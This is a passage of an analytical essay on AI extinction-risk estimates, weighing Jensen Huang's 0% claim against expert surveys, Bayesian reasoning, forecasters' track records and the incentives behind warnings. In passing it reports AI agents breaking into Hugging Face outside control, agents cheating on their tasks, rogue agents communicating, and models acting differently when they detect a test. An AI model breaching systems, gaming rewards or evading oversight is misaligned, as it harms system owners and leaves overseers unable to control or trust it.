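Whether a measure is worth taking depends only on whether p, the probability of catastrophe, is above C / L, the cost of the measure divided by the loss from the catastrophe. If the measure costs a thousandth as much as the catastrophe, it is worth taking at any probability above 0.1%, so people who estimate 1%, 5% and 20% would all reach the same decision. Their disagreement would matter for a much more expensive measure. A measure that only reduces the risk, rather than eliminating it, needs a higher probability to be worthwhile. This reasoning is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to prefer policies that do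 not depend on the estimate, though they would object to treating the lowest estimates as if they had been checked.

### Whether zero has better grounds

The same three routes are open to someone defending 0%. Counting past cases doesn't help much. Statisticians have a rule of thumb that after n independent trials without an event, one can be about 95% confident that its chance per trial is below 3/n. Ruling out even a 1% chance per year this way would take 300 uneventful years with AI of the relevant kind, and there have been no years with such AI. Huang also has no theory of how superhuman systems behave that others could test, so his zero is a personal judgement too.

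There are still reasons to give a very low number. People rightly give tiny probabilities to most disasters that nobody has seen, without demanding a study of each. Killing every human being would be extremely difficult, especially within four years, because people live on every continent and in all sorts of conditions. Huang may also have used "0%" loosely, for a number that rounds to zero, and it would be unfair to expect mathematical precision in a television interview.

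However, any chance under 0.5% rounds to 0%, and a 0.4% chance of everyone now alive dying is equivalent, on average, to more than 30 million deaths. If Huang meant a chance like that, he was describing a risk that most governments would take seriously. If he meant that catastrophe by 2030 is impossible, his claim has a problem unrelated to AI.

The problem comes from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Write H for the hypothesis that a catastrophe is coming by 2030, and E for some piece of evidence:

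P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not-H) × P(not-H)]

Suppose researchers find evidence that is 1,000 times as likely to turn up if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Someone who had put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% should now put it at about 50%, since (1,000 × 0.001) / (1,000 × 0.001 + 0.999) ≈ 0.50. Someone who began at one in a million should go up to about 0.1%. But for someone who began at exactly zero, the top of the fraction is 1,000 × 0, so the answer is still zero. No evidence, however strong, could change this person's mind, which fits badly with a claim to be scientific.

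Huang is probably not in that position, since he tells laboratories not to release models they can't control. That advice is a reason to read his zero as "very small", and to ask how small and on what grounds.

Many people will nevertheless treat 1 January 2031 as the day that settles the argument. It will settle very little. Suppose that one forecaster says 0% by the end of 2030 and another says 10%, and that an observer considers them equally credible. The first gave survival a probability of 1, the second a probability of 0.9. If the world is still there, the observer should multiply the odds in favour of the first forecaster by

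1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11.

The odds go from even to 1.11 to 1, so the observer's confidence in the first forecaster rises from 50% to about 53%. If both forecasters repeated their forecasts each period, the odds would reach 20 to 1 only after 29 safe periods in a row. A catastrophe would immediately refute the forecast of zero, but nobody would be left to record it, so a public record of extinction forecasts can only count against the people who warned.

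Evidence from the steps that could lead to a catastrophe is more useful. According to Constantin, Hinton said in October that a few years earlier people had dismissed AI agents that go rogue and learn to talk to each other as science fiction, "and it's all happened". Such a development does not show that extinction is likely, but forecasters can make conflicting predictions about it and find out who was right. The result may change the relative odds of their views far more than another year without a catastrophe would.

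### What researchers and forecasters say when asked

Several groups have tried to improve on one scientist's gut feeling by surveying many people. Their results differ, partly because they asked different people different questions.

The largest of these efforts is a survey by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. In autumn 2023 it questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, about 15% of those it had invited. Grace and colleagues published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked respondents for the probability of future AI advances "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, and the mean was about 16% because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents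 gave a chance of at least 10%, so Hinton's estimate is not unusual among researchers.

The survey's results also give reason for caution about its numbers. Another group of respondents answered a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Every such case would also count under the broader question, so the narrower outcome can't be more likely. Yet its median estimate was 10%, twice the median for the broader question. Describing a particular route to disaster seems to make people think the disaster is more likely.

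In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 participants made forecasts, exchanged reasons and tried to persuade each other. They included superforecasters and experts on AI, biology, nuclear weapons and other risks. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

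Those figures cover every cause. In the full tournament report, Karger and colleagues (2023) give a median of 3% for extinction caused by AI among the AI experts, and 0.38% among the superforecasters. Both groups put the chance by 2030 well below 0.1%. These 2030 forecasts are the best support available for Huang's zero if it is read as a rounded number, although they predate ChatGPT and later developments that have alarmed people.

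The wording mattered here too, though a person's belief about the end of the world should not depend on the format of the answer. When the organisers later asked educated members of the public for a percentage, the median answer was several percent. When they asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and gave the odds of some other rare events for comparison, the median was far below one in a million.

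The Forecasting Research Institute launched the tournament's successor, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in June 2025. It regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of a survey from May and June 2026, in which panellists estimated the chance that a single AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters.

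| Survey | Who answered | Event | Period | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | The same, through inability to control AI | No date | 10% |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
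| LEAP, 2026 | Experts | AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | By 2050 | 62% |
| LEAP, 2026 | Superforecasters | AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | By 2050 | 70% |

The LEAP question measures how many people expect serious harm from AI, and its threshold of fifty deaths is the scale of a plane crash. A person could answer 70% to it and still agree with Huang about the end of the world. The last column therefore doesn't show that forecasters became ten times as worried between 2023 and 2026.

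Even the people who run such surveys can misreport an answer as a probability. After LEAP's launch, a reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP* objected that the institute had done this with a question about "rapid" AI progress. The question asked panellists to guess what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the "rapid" scenario best matched the state of AI. The average expert's guess was 23%, which is an estimate of other people's opinions, not a 23% chance of rapid progress. The institute corrected its report.

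### What agreement and disagreement can show

These surveys settle part of Huang's argument by showing that worry about extinction is common among AI researchers and not limited to a few people at Anthropic. But they measure beliefs, so they can't show that the worry is correct. If a thousand researchers have read the same handful of arguments, their agreement is much weaker evidence than a thousand independent observations. Expertise in training models also doesn't imply knowledge of how a society will cope with them.

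Experts have a mixed record of forecasting AI. In another LEAP survey, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming benchmark in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Results from after the survey closed suggested that this was a substantial underestimate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Underestimating AI progress does not support complacency, but it also does not show that the experts' estimates of extinction risk are too low, because progress on programming problems is not the same as danger.

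The superforecasters' low estimate from 2022 deserves some weight because they had forecast well on other questions, but it may no longer reflect their view of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert and nine years earlier than the public. Since they expect faster progress than the experts do, they are not obviously sceptical about AI, whatever they think about extinction.

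Months of argument in the 2022 tournament did little to bring the two sides together. To find out why, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) had eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics discuss their differences over eight weeks for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The groups were much closer about the next thousand years, with the sceptics giving about a 30% chance of some extremely bad outcome involving AI and the worried group about 40%, so much of their apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was about timing.

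At least one of those groups must be badly wrong about this century, and nobody can yet tell which. The gap between their estimates matters more for some decisions than for others. A measure that would prevent extinction and costs 0.1% of the loss from extinction passes the test p > C / L even at the superforecasters' 0.38%. If it costs 2% of that loss, it passes at the AI experts' 3% but fails at 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest in the second case, because the decision depends on which estimate is right.

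## The record of alarming predictions about AI

One of Huang's arguments against the warnings is that the people who issue them have been wrong before. "Their track record is literally horrible," he told Klein in September 2026, as Scribner reports. If someone's forecasts about AI keep failing, a listener has a reason to discount the next one without working out what is wrong with it.

Huang had listed alarming predictions about AI the week before, at the All-In Summit. The transcript that 龙 published includes six. Huang said that all six had proved wrong and that people should record such predictions and hold someone responsible for them. He didn't say who had made them, but four match a statement by an identifiable person or company. The transcript is a Chinese translation, so small differences in wording mean little, but differences in the numbers matter.

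| Speaker and date | Original statement | Original deadline | Huang's version | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | AI will do better than radiologists, so stop training them | Five years, perhaps ten | No radiologists left in five years | More radiologists than in 2016 |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code | Three to six months | Six to twelve months | Missed; later true of leading laboratories' code, or nearly so |
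| Dario Amodei, May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs | One to five years | Half of entry-level jobs gone in six to nine months | Has not happened; runs to 2030 |
| OpenAI, February 2019 | Full GPT-2 model withheld for fear of misuse | None | Too dangerous to release | Released in November 2019 |
| Unclear | Llama 3 is too dangerous to release | None | The same | Released in 2024 |
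| Unclear | Half of office jobs will disappear | Unclear | Next year | Has not happened |

### Radiologists

Hinton made his prediction on stage at a machine learning conference in Toronto. According to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do a better job than radiologists within five years, or ten at most, and that people should therefore stop training them. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there and found the argument compelling, recalls that the AI researchers Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio were also on stage and did not object.

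Huang left out the longer, ten-year deadline, which a commenter in the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* puts at November 2026, about two months after Huang spoke. Two more months would not have made the prediction come true. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years and that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 jobs for radiologists. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reports that training programmes offered a record 1,478 places in March 2026.

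The popular claim that demand for radiologists has risen by 26% is unreliable. It appears in *Geoffrey Hinton Could Perhaps Be Right About AI… but Wrong About Radiologists* (Dans, 2026) and looks like a misreading of a forecast that the supply of radiologists will grow by 26% over the next 30 years, which Radiology Business reported in *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

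Huang explains the failure by separating a job's tasks from its purpose. In the Klein interview, summarised at length in *黄仁勋最新访谈* (冷眸, 2026), he says that reading scans is a task, while a radiologist's purpose is to diagnose disease. Gans cites evidence for this, an estimate that diagnosis takes up only about a third of radiologists' time. Radiologists were also protected because American public health insurance pays for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and because their case loads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

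In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Even this narrower claim was too early. Radiology's Last Exam, run by researchers at Ashoka University in India, tests general-purpose AI models on difficult scans. In the first version, from September 2025, the best model diagnosed 30% of the cases correctly, while experienced radiologists diagnosed 83%. A newer Google model reached 57%, according to *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. On the 2026 version, which also takes into account how confident each answer is, radiologists scored 988.7 points out of 2,000 and the best of 16 AI models scored 758, The Decoder reports.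 Specialised programs do well on single questions, such as whether a chest scan shows nodules, but a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to do a day's work.

Huang told the All-In audience that AI had already automated the reading of scans. By that account, Hinton's technical forecast was more accurate than these results indicate.

### Code and office jobs

Amodei made his forecast about code on 10 March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Huang's version has a longer deadline than the original, so not all of his mistakes make the forecasters look worse.

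The original deadline passed in September 2025, when people were still writing most of the world's code. Amodei said the next month that the forecast had come true within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with, but he had not limited it to such companies. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories. Amodei was wrong about the date and how widely the change would spread, but Huang's verdict of "wrong" omits how quickly events moved towards the forecast.

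Huang raised a different objection with Klein. According to 冷眸, he described a prediction that agents would write 90% of code and that nobody would therefore need software engineers, and he called only the second half completely wrong. He said that engineers exist to invent things and solve problems, and that writing code is one of their tasks. This is more defensible than what he said at the summit, but it does not contradict Amodei's forecast for 2025. Amodei had said in the same talk that programmers would still have to decide what to build, although he expected AI to eventually do that too.

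Amodei made the forecast about entry-level work in a May 2025 interview with Axios, saying AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Huang shortened the time frame to six to nine months and dropped "white-collar". His time frame ended by February 2026, whereas Amodei's runs until May 2030. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Amodei has since argued that AI may also transform and expand some kinds of work.

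Nothing close to the halving in Amodei's forecast has happened, but there are signs of a smaller effect. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13% relative to less exposed work. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, worries that AI may be taking over the routine work on which beginners used to learn, and so blocking entry to occupations that it does not eliminate. Neither comes close to confirming the forecast, but it is too early to say that it has failed.

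It is unclear who claimed that half of office jobs would disappear within a year. The claim may be Amodei's warning again, but it also resembles a forecast by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, who said in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most office tasks within 12 to 18 months. That period runs until as late as August 2027. Suleyman was talking about tasks, which Huang insists are different from jobs.

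### Models too dangerous to release

GPT-2 was an early language model that could write a few passable paragraphs. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 but released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November, reporting no strong evidence of misuse so far.

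OpenAI took a precaution, which it dropped after nine months, but it never predicted a disaster. The precaution may have been unnecessary, and the phrase "too dangerous to release", which journalists made famous, looks silly now that anyone can download more capable models. But Huang recommended a similar precaution at the same summit where he mocked this one, telling laboratories to keep their work inside the company until it was ready for release.

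Huang did not say who had called Llama 3 too dangerous. Meta published the first Llama 3 models in April 2024 and a much larger one in July. Critics of such releases objected more generally that a company cannot recall a model once anyone can download it and remove its safeguards. Nobody has traced a disaster to Llama 3, which counts against any claim that releasing it would cause one but is weak evidence about models several years more advanced.

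### From radiologists to loss of control

Only two of the six items, the ones about radiologists and code, are clearly wrong predictions by an identifiable forecaster. Four of the six are about work and two are about people misusing a model, so none is about loss of control. Huang must therefore also assume that people who misjudge AI's effect on jobs will misjudge whether anyone can control it.

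Huang's criticism has some merit in the cases of Hinton and Amodei. Both expected a technical advance to change the world almost as soon as it arrived, but institutions moved more slowly than they expected. A forecast that AI could kill everyone within ten years may have the same weakness, because a lot would have to happen quickly outside the computer.

However, AI spread slowly in radiology in large part because people could refuse it. A hospital can decline to buy the software, and an insurer can decline to pay for a scan that no doctor has read. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need anyone to adopt them, so slow adoption offers much less protection if a system escapes people's control.

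The premise is even weaker for people who made none of these forecasts. Huang says "they" as if dozens of people shared one forecasting record. Coxon and Hubinger, whose statements set off the September dispute, are not responsible for what Hinton said about radiologists in 2016.

The radiology episode is a good reason to distrust Hinton's certainty, but he no longer claims to be certain. In 2016 he thought the outcome was "completely obvious", whereas he now calls his estimate of the risk of catastrophe a wild guess.

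### Cantrill's argument about expertise

The software engineer Bryan Cantrill makes a better argument from the same failure in *Fool's Expertise* (2026). He complains that Huang told Klein that Hinton had been wrong but didn't explain why. In Cantrill's view, Hinton knew about neural networks but made a claim far outside his expertise, without asking what radiologists do. Cantrill thinks people who predict an AI catastrophe keep making this mistake, and that interviewers like Klein let them because they treat an AI expert as an expert on everything AI might affect.

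He thinks the mistake is especially dangerous with catastrophes, because they involve long chains of causes that run through several fields, and someone who fully understands one link may not understand the others. This is why American investigators send a team of different specialists to a transport accident. Cantrill wants people who worry about an AI-designed virus to ask experts on making viruses, and he recommends the RAND report on extinction risk as a model. Its researchers consulted eleven RAND experts, including six on biotechnology and two on nuclear weapons, and deliberately left out AI experts.

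This improves on Huang's argument because it explains the failure and identifies which claims to discount. It also applies to people like Coxon and Hubinger, who had no part in the radiology forecast.

Gans separates Hinton's prediction that AI would do the diagnostic task, which was within Hinton's expertise, from his prescription that people should stop training radiologists, which was not. The argument that humans could lose control of AI also spans more than one field. AI researchers study whether training produces the intended goals and whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test, but whether an escaped system could kill eight billion people is mainly a question for other specialists. Cantrill's objection is therefore much stronger against the last step of the argument than against the earlier ones.

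The RAND researchers also left out AI experts because they wanted to avoid predicting how AI's abilities would develop. They asked instead what an AI system would need to be able to do in each scenario, which limits what their report can show. A virologist can say how hard it is to make a new pathogen, but has no special knowledge of what AI systems will be able to do in ten years. By Cantrill's own reasoning, assessing the chain requires both kinds of expert.

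But Hinton was also too early about AI's ability to read images, which was the part he knew best. This is a problem for Cantrill's diagnosis, since Hinton's mistake was not only about radiologists' work. It is also a problem for anyone who relies on AI researchers for dates, because people who understand how a technology works do not necessarily know how fast it will improve.

### What a list of misses leaves out

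Anyone who makes many predictions makes some bad ones, so a critic could compile a list like Huang's about almost anybody. Judging a forecaster's reliability also requires knowing the correct predictions. Six failures would be a terrible record out of seven confident forecasts but a very good one out of sixty. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous online archive of failed predictions, has the same limitation as Huang's list. It also gives Hinton's deadline as 2021, with no mention of ten years.

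Huang has said that "all" of Hinton's predictions were wrong, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). But Hinton's most important prediction, that neural networks would work, was right, and few people have profited more from it than Huang. Hinton insisted on it for decades while much of the field doubted it. In 2012 he and two students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a network they had trained on two Nvidia graphics cards.

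Another of Amodei's correct predictions is more relevant to loss of control. In 2016, the year of the radiology remark, he and five other researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper described how a system might find a way to collect its reward without doing what its designers wanted. Ten years later, OpenAI's agents were cheating on their tasks. This prediction was safer than the one about code, because the paper gave no date and researchers already knew of small examples. But it concerned how AI systems behave, which none of Huang's six items does.

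A list of failed predictions is least useful for judging warnings of human extinction, because anyone alive to check such a warning will find that it hasn't come true, whether or not it was sound. Forecasts of earlier steps, such as what AI will be able to do, are a better test.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

Many forecasters have underestimated progress on those earlier steps, most clearly in mathematics. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict how well AI would do on MATH, a set of school competition problems. They expected the best score in June 2022 to be about 13%, but it was about 50%.

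Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made a similar mistake when they forecast whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, but models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did it in July 2025. The same group of superforecasters gave the 0.38% estimate of extinction from AI that supports Huang's case. One wrong forecast does not discredit that estimate, just as the radiology remark does not discredit Hinton's. But a critic who rejects Hinton's estimate because of the radiology remark would also have to reject the superforecasters' estimate because of their Olympiad forecast.

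In 2026 AI solved famous open problems in mathematics, and some forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) gives the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason for the change.

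The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, made a larger change in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Every author now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development down. Before the update, even the author who expected it soonest gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

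The revised forecasts are still predictions, and their new dates could prove wrong, as Amodei's did. A list of underestimates is also as selective as Huang's list of false alarms. Together, the two lists suggest that forecasters have tended to underestimate how well AI would do on tests and overestimate how quickly it would change people's work. This pattern does not favour either side, because loss of control depends on both what AI systems can do and what happens when they act in the world.

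### Huang's own forecasts

Huang's own record is also mixed. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman, in an interview that Lockwood quotes, "When I'm wrong, pretty much everybody sees it."

In March 2024 Huang guessed that within five years AI would do well on any test people could give it. That was one way of defining artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI as capable as a person. Two and a half years later, when the All-In hosts asked whether AGI had arrived, he said he thought it had, which would mean his earlier guess was too cautious. But by then he was describing superhuman performance in single fields such as driving, which is an easier standard.

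In January 2025 Huang said that very useful quantum computers were probably 15 to 30 years away, and shares in companies that build them fell sharply. By June he was saying that the technology had reached an inflection point.

One of Huang's predictions closely resembles Hinton's. In February 2024 he told a conference in Dubai that the usual advice that every child should learn to program was almost exactly wrong, because AI would let people instruct computers in ordinary language. Hinton had also based advice about what young people should study on the expected automation of a task. Huang now cites software engineers, alongside radiologists, as examples of people whose work will survive the automation of their main task.

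Several of Huang's forecasts have no deadline. In January 2025 he said the "ChatGPT moment" for robotics was around the corner, and a year later he said it was "nearly here" (Goldman, 2026, *A year ago, Nvidia’s Jensen Huang said the ‘ChatGPT moment’ for robotics*). He also thinks OpenAI will be the first "multitrillion-dollar hyperscale company" (Roytburg, 2025, *Jensen Huang doesn’t care about Sam Altman’s AI hype fears*). Critics can't show that forecasts like these have failed, but Amodei gave dates, which left him open to criticism.

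When asked whether companies would still need junior staff, Huang told Klein to wait two years, until the first students to have grown up with generative AI leave university and look for work.

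## What "cheap" can mean, and who gains from warning or reassuring

A poor forecasting record is a reason to doubt the forecasters' judgement, but by calling the warnings "cheap", Huang also questioned their good faith. In Berlin he probably meant that the warnings were a tawdry way of getting attention. The word could also mean that a warning serves a hidden interest, which Huang had alleged a month earlier, or that the speaker loses nothing by giving it. No report has Huang making this last complaint. That sense of the word comes from economics, and it is useful here because it offers a way to test whether people believe the warnings they give.

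The simplest explanation for the warnings is that the people giving them believe what they say. Huang left this out when he told CBS News that they must have "ulterior reasons".

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it brings no expense or penalty, whether it is true or false. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel gave the idea its standard mathematical form in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, a speaker has information that a listener needs, but wants the listener to act a little differently than the listener would if fully informed. Crawford and Sobel showed that as their interests diverge, the speaker's messages become vaguer, until the messages carry no information.

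Suppose the danger from AI lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely beforehand. The listener wants precautions that match the danger, and the speaker wants them 0.1 higher. The speaker can't credibly report the exact level, because the listener expects exaggeration. The most the speaker can convey is whether the danger is above or below 0.3. The listener will then choose the middle of the range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". The cutoff is 0.3 because at that level the speaker wants precautions of 0.4, halfway between those two choices, and so has no reason to prefer either message. If the speaker wants precautions at least 0.25 higher than the listener does, the listener learns nothing.

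The model works the same way for someone who wants fewer precautions than the truth justifies. With a bias of 0.1 in that direction, the dividing line moves to 0.7.

Michael Spence described a way out in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Every job applicant claims to be able, so the claim alone tells an employer little. But if able people find studying easier, a degree can identify them even when the course teaches nothing useful. Such an act is a costly signal. It separates sincere speakers from insincere ones when

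cost to a sincere speaker < gain from being believed < cost to an insincere speaker.

Take a listener who thinks it equally likely that a researcher is sincere or insincere about AI risk. If 80% of sincere researchers and 80% of insincere ones would issue a warning, hearing one should leave the listener at 50%. Now suppose that the researcher resigns over the issue, and that 40% of sincere researchers would do so but only 5% of insincere ones. Then

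P(sincere given resignation) = 0.5 × 0.40 / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.89.

These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The example shows that judging a warning means asking how much less likely an insincere person would have been to give it than a sincere one.

### What the warners gave up

Jacob Coxon's resignation comes closest to a costly signal. He told Mills that Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before their shares vest, and he left after four. His shares would have vested in early November, shortly before Anthropic went public. Mills doesn't give their value.

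The timing of the resignation is better evidence of sincerity than the sum given up. Someone who was tired of the job or wanted to be famous could have waited two months and left with the shares. Waiting would also have been easier for an insincere person. Money matters less to someone who thinks AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and going to work is harder for someone who thinks the work might contribute to that. Spence's argument requires that leaving early be harder for an insincere person than for a sincere one, as it would be here. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, did so after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested.

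"I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," Coxon said. He still holds shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, which seems unlikely to be an attempt to promote either. His resignation is weaker evidence that he wasn't seeking attention. Mills counted more than 115 million views of his announcement within about a day, and a person can turn that kind of fame into money or influence. Huang may not have had Coxon in mind, since he praised an Anthropic whistleblower on stage in mid-September.

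Stanciuc reported that Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon. Hubinger kept his job, and nobody has reported that agreeing harmed him. But an employee who only wanted to raise Anthropic's value would probably not have admitted that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

The staff who signed the letter about competitive pressure took a smaller risk. They used their own names, so managers and future employers can see who signed, which makes the letter more informative than an anonymous poll. With more than 1,300 signatures, though, hardly anyone stands out. The number is also less impressive than the same number of independent decisions would be, because people sign more easily once their colleagues have.

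Dario Amodei published his call for a slower pace while his company, Anthropic, was raising money. The Business Index's *Why an Anthropic Researcher's Exit Could Rattle AI's $2 Trillion Bet* (2026) put Anthropic's hoped-for valuation at $2 trillion the week Coxon left. Anthropic went public on 19 November and sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest IPO on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

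The share sale suggests that publishing the essay cost the company little. An insincere chief executive could have published the same words and still raised the money. But the sale does not show that the essay was advertising, because investors may have bought the shares despite the warning. Companies that sell shares in the United States must also disclose serious risks to their business, so their executives have a legal reason to mention danger. Amodei's position would cost Anthropic money, and so be stronger evidence of sincerity, if the company held back a profitable model while a competitor released one.

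### How the laboratories could profit from fear

Huang has given two accounts of what the laboratories want from governments. In July he said some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage". Hong reports that on CBS he said almost the reverse, that they were "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have". Both could be true of a company that wants one mild national law to replace several stricter ones. But a company that wants heavy rules for its competitors will lobby for something different from one that wants to escape rules itself, and Huang did not say which companies wanted which.

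The July version describes a familiar problem, which is that many costs of regulation are fixed and so weigh most on small companies. Suppose a law requires a safety evaluation costing $20 million. That is about 0.025% of what Anthropic raised in November, but two thirds of the funds of a startup with $30 million. A large laboratory could sincerely want the evaluation and also benefit when the startup gives up. Huang's own proposal to use outside auditors could have the same effect.

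The CBS version of the charge fits some of the warners poorly, because Coxon's temporary ban and the auditors requested in the employees' letter would each add a restriction. The charge is more plausible for executives, who negotiate over the details of bills and might accept a new duty in exchange for protection from an old one.

The economist Bruce Yandle described this mixture of motives in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers benefited because the bans closed their legal competitors for the day. Finding a bootlegger in such a coalition is a good reason to read the law carefully, especially its exemptions, but it doesn't show whether the Baptists are sincere.

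Laboratories might also gain by seeming powerful. A company that says its technology could one day kill everyone is also telling investors that the technology will be extraordinarily capable. Coxon expected people to suspect this motive and wrote in his announcement, "This is not a marketing stunt."

A reputation for danger can also hurt a company. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the Trump administration had placed export controls on Anthropic's latest models, and that the company then closed all public access to them over security concerns. In July, Axios described Amodei as at the centre of high-stakes fights with the Pentagon and the White House over how the government should use advanced AI. A company that wants to look impressive can publish test results instead of warnings, with much less risk that the government will restrict its product.

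Huang has also suggested that fear sells cybersecurity, and it probably does. A bank that has read about AI systems breaking into computers has a reason to pay for AI that finds weaknesses first, and the laboratories can supply it. But the bank would buy the same protection even if it thought human extinction was impossible, because it is afraid of a break-in. The desire to sell security therefore explains warnings about hacking much better than warnings about extinction. Nvidia can profit from the same fear, since its monitoring product for AI agents runs on Nvidia processors.

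### What Nvidia gains from reassurance

*Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* (Hess, 2026) describes Nvidia as the world's most valuable company, with interests in many parts of the AI industry, and a major backer of data-centre construction. Huang holds roughly $140 billion of Nvidia shares, so he gains or loses about $1.4 billion whenever the share price moves by 1%. If governments banned companies from improving their models, the companies would need fewer chips for training but would still need chips to run their existing models, so Nvidia would lose only part of its business.

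Nvidia has also invested in its customers. In September 2025 it signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. In February 2026, Huang said this was "never a commitment", Fortune (2026) reported. He expected Nvidia to invest far less, though probably still more than it had ever invested in anything. In November 2025 Nvidia also committed up to $10 billion to Anthropic.

These investments complicate the idea that Huang gains by reassuring people while the laboratories gain by warning them. If Huang is right that doomsday warnings are marketing that inflates the value of OpenAI and Anthropic, the warnings also raise the value of Nvidia's stakes, and he is attacking something that makes Nvidia money. The more obvious reading is that chip sales matter more to Nvidia than its stakes do, and that he is protecting those sales.

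Buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia another interest. Nvidia confirmed on 3 September that it would buy the company, as reported in Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*, published on 4 December, reports that Nvidia still expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. Nvidia would pay shareholders about $11.9 billion and put up to $1 billion towards keeping employees. The platform would stay independent and not favour Nvidia's chips over competitors'.

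Hugging Face distributes models that anyone can download, so a law against releasing powerful models this way would hurt its business. The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Hess adds that a separate antitrust investigation into Nvidia's broader practices has been going on for years.

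Nvidia has needed things from Washington for some time. It opposed the Biden administration's limits on selling chips to China, and in June 2026 Huang told officials to be "very specific about the risk" before setting export controls, as Fortune reports. He makes the same demand of people who warn about extinction. Amodei has publicly argued for tighter controls on chip exports, so he and Huang were, well before September, on opposite sides of a dispute worth a lot of money to Nvidia.

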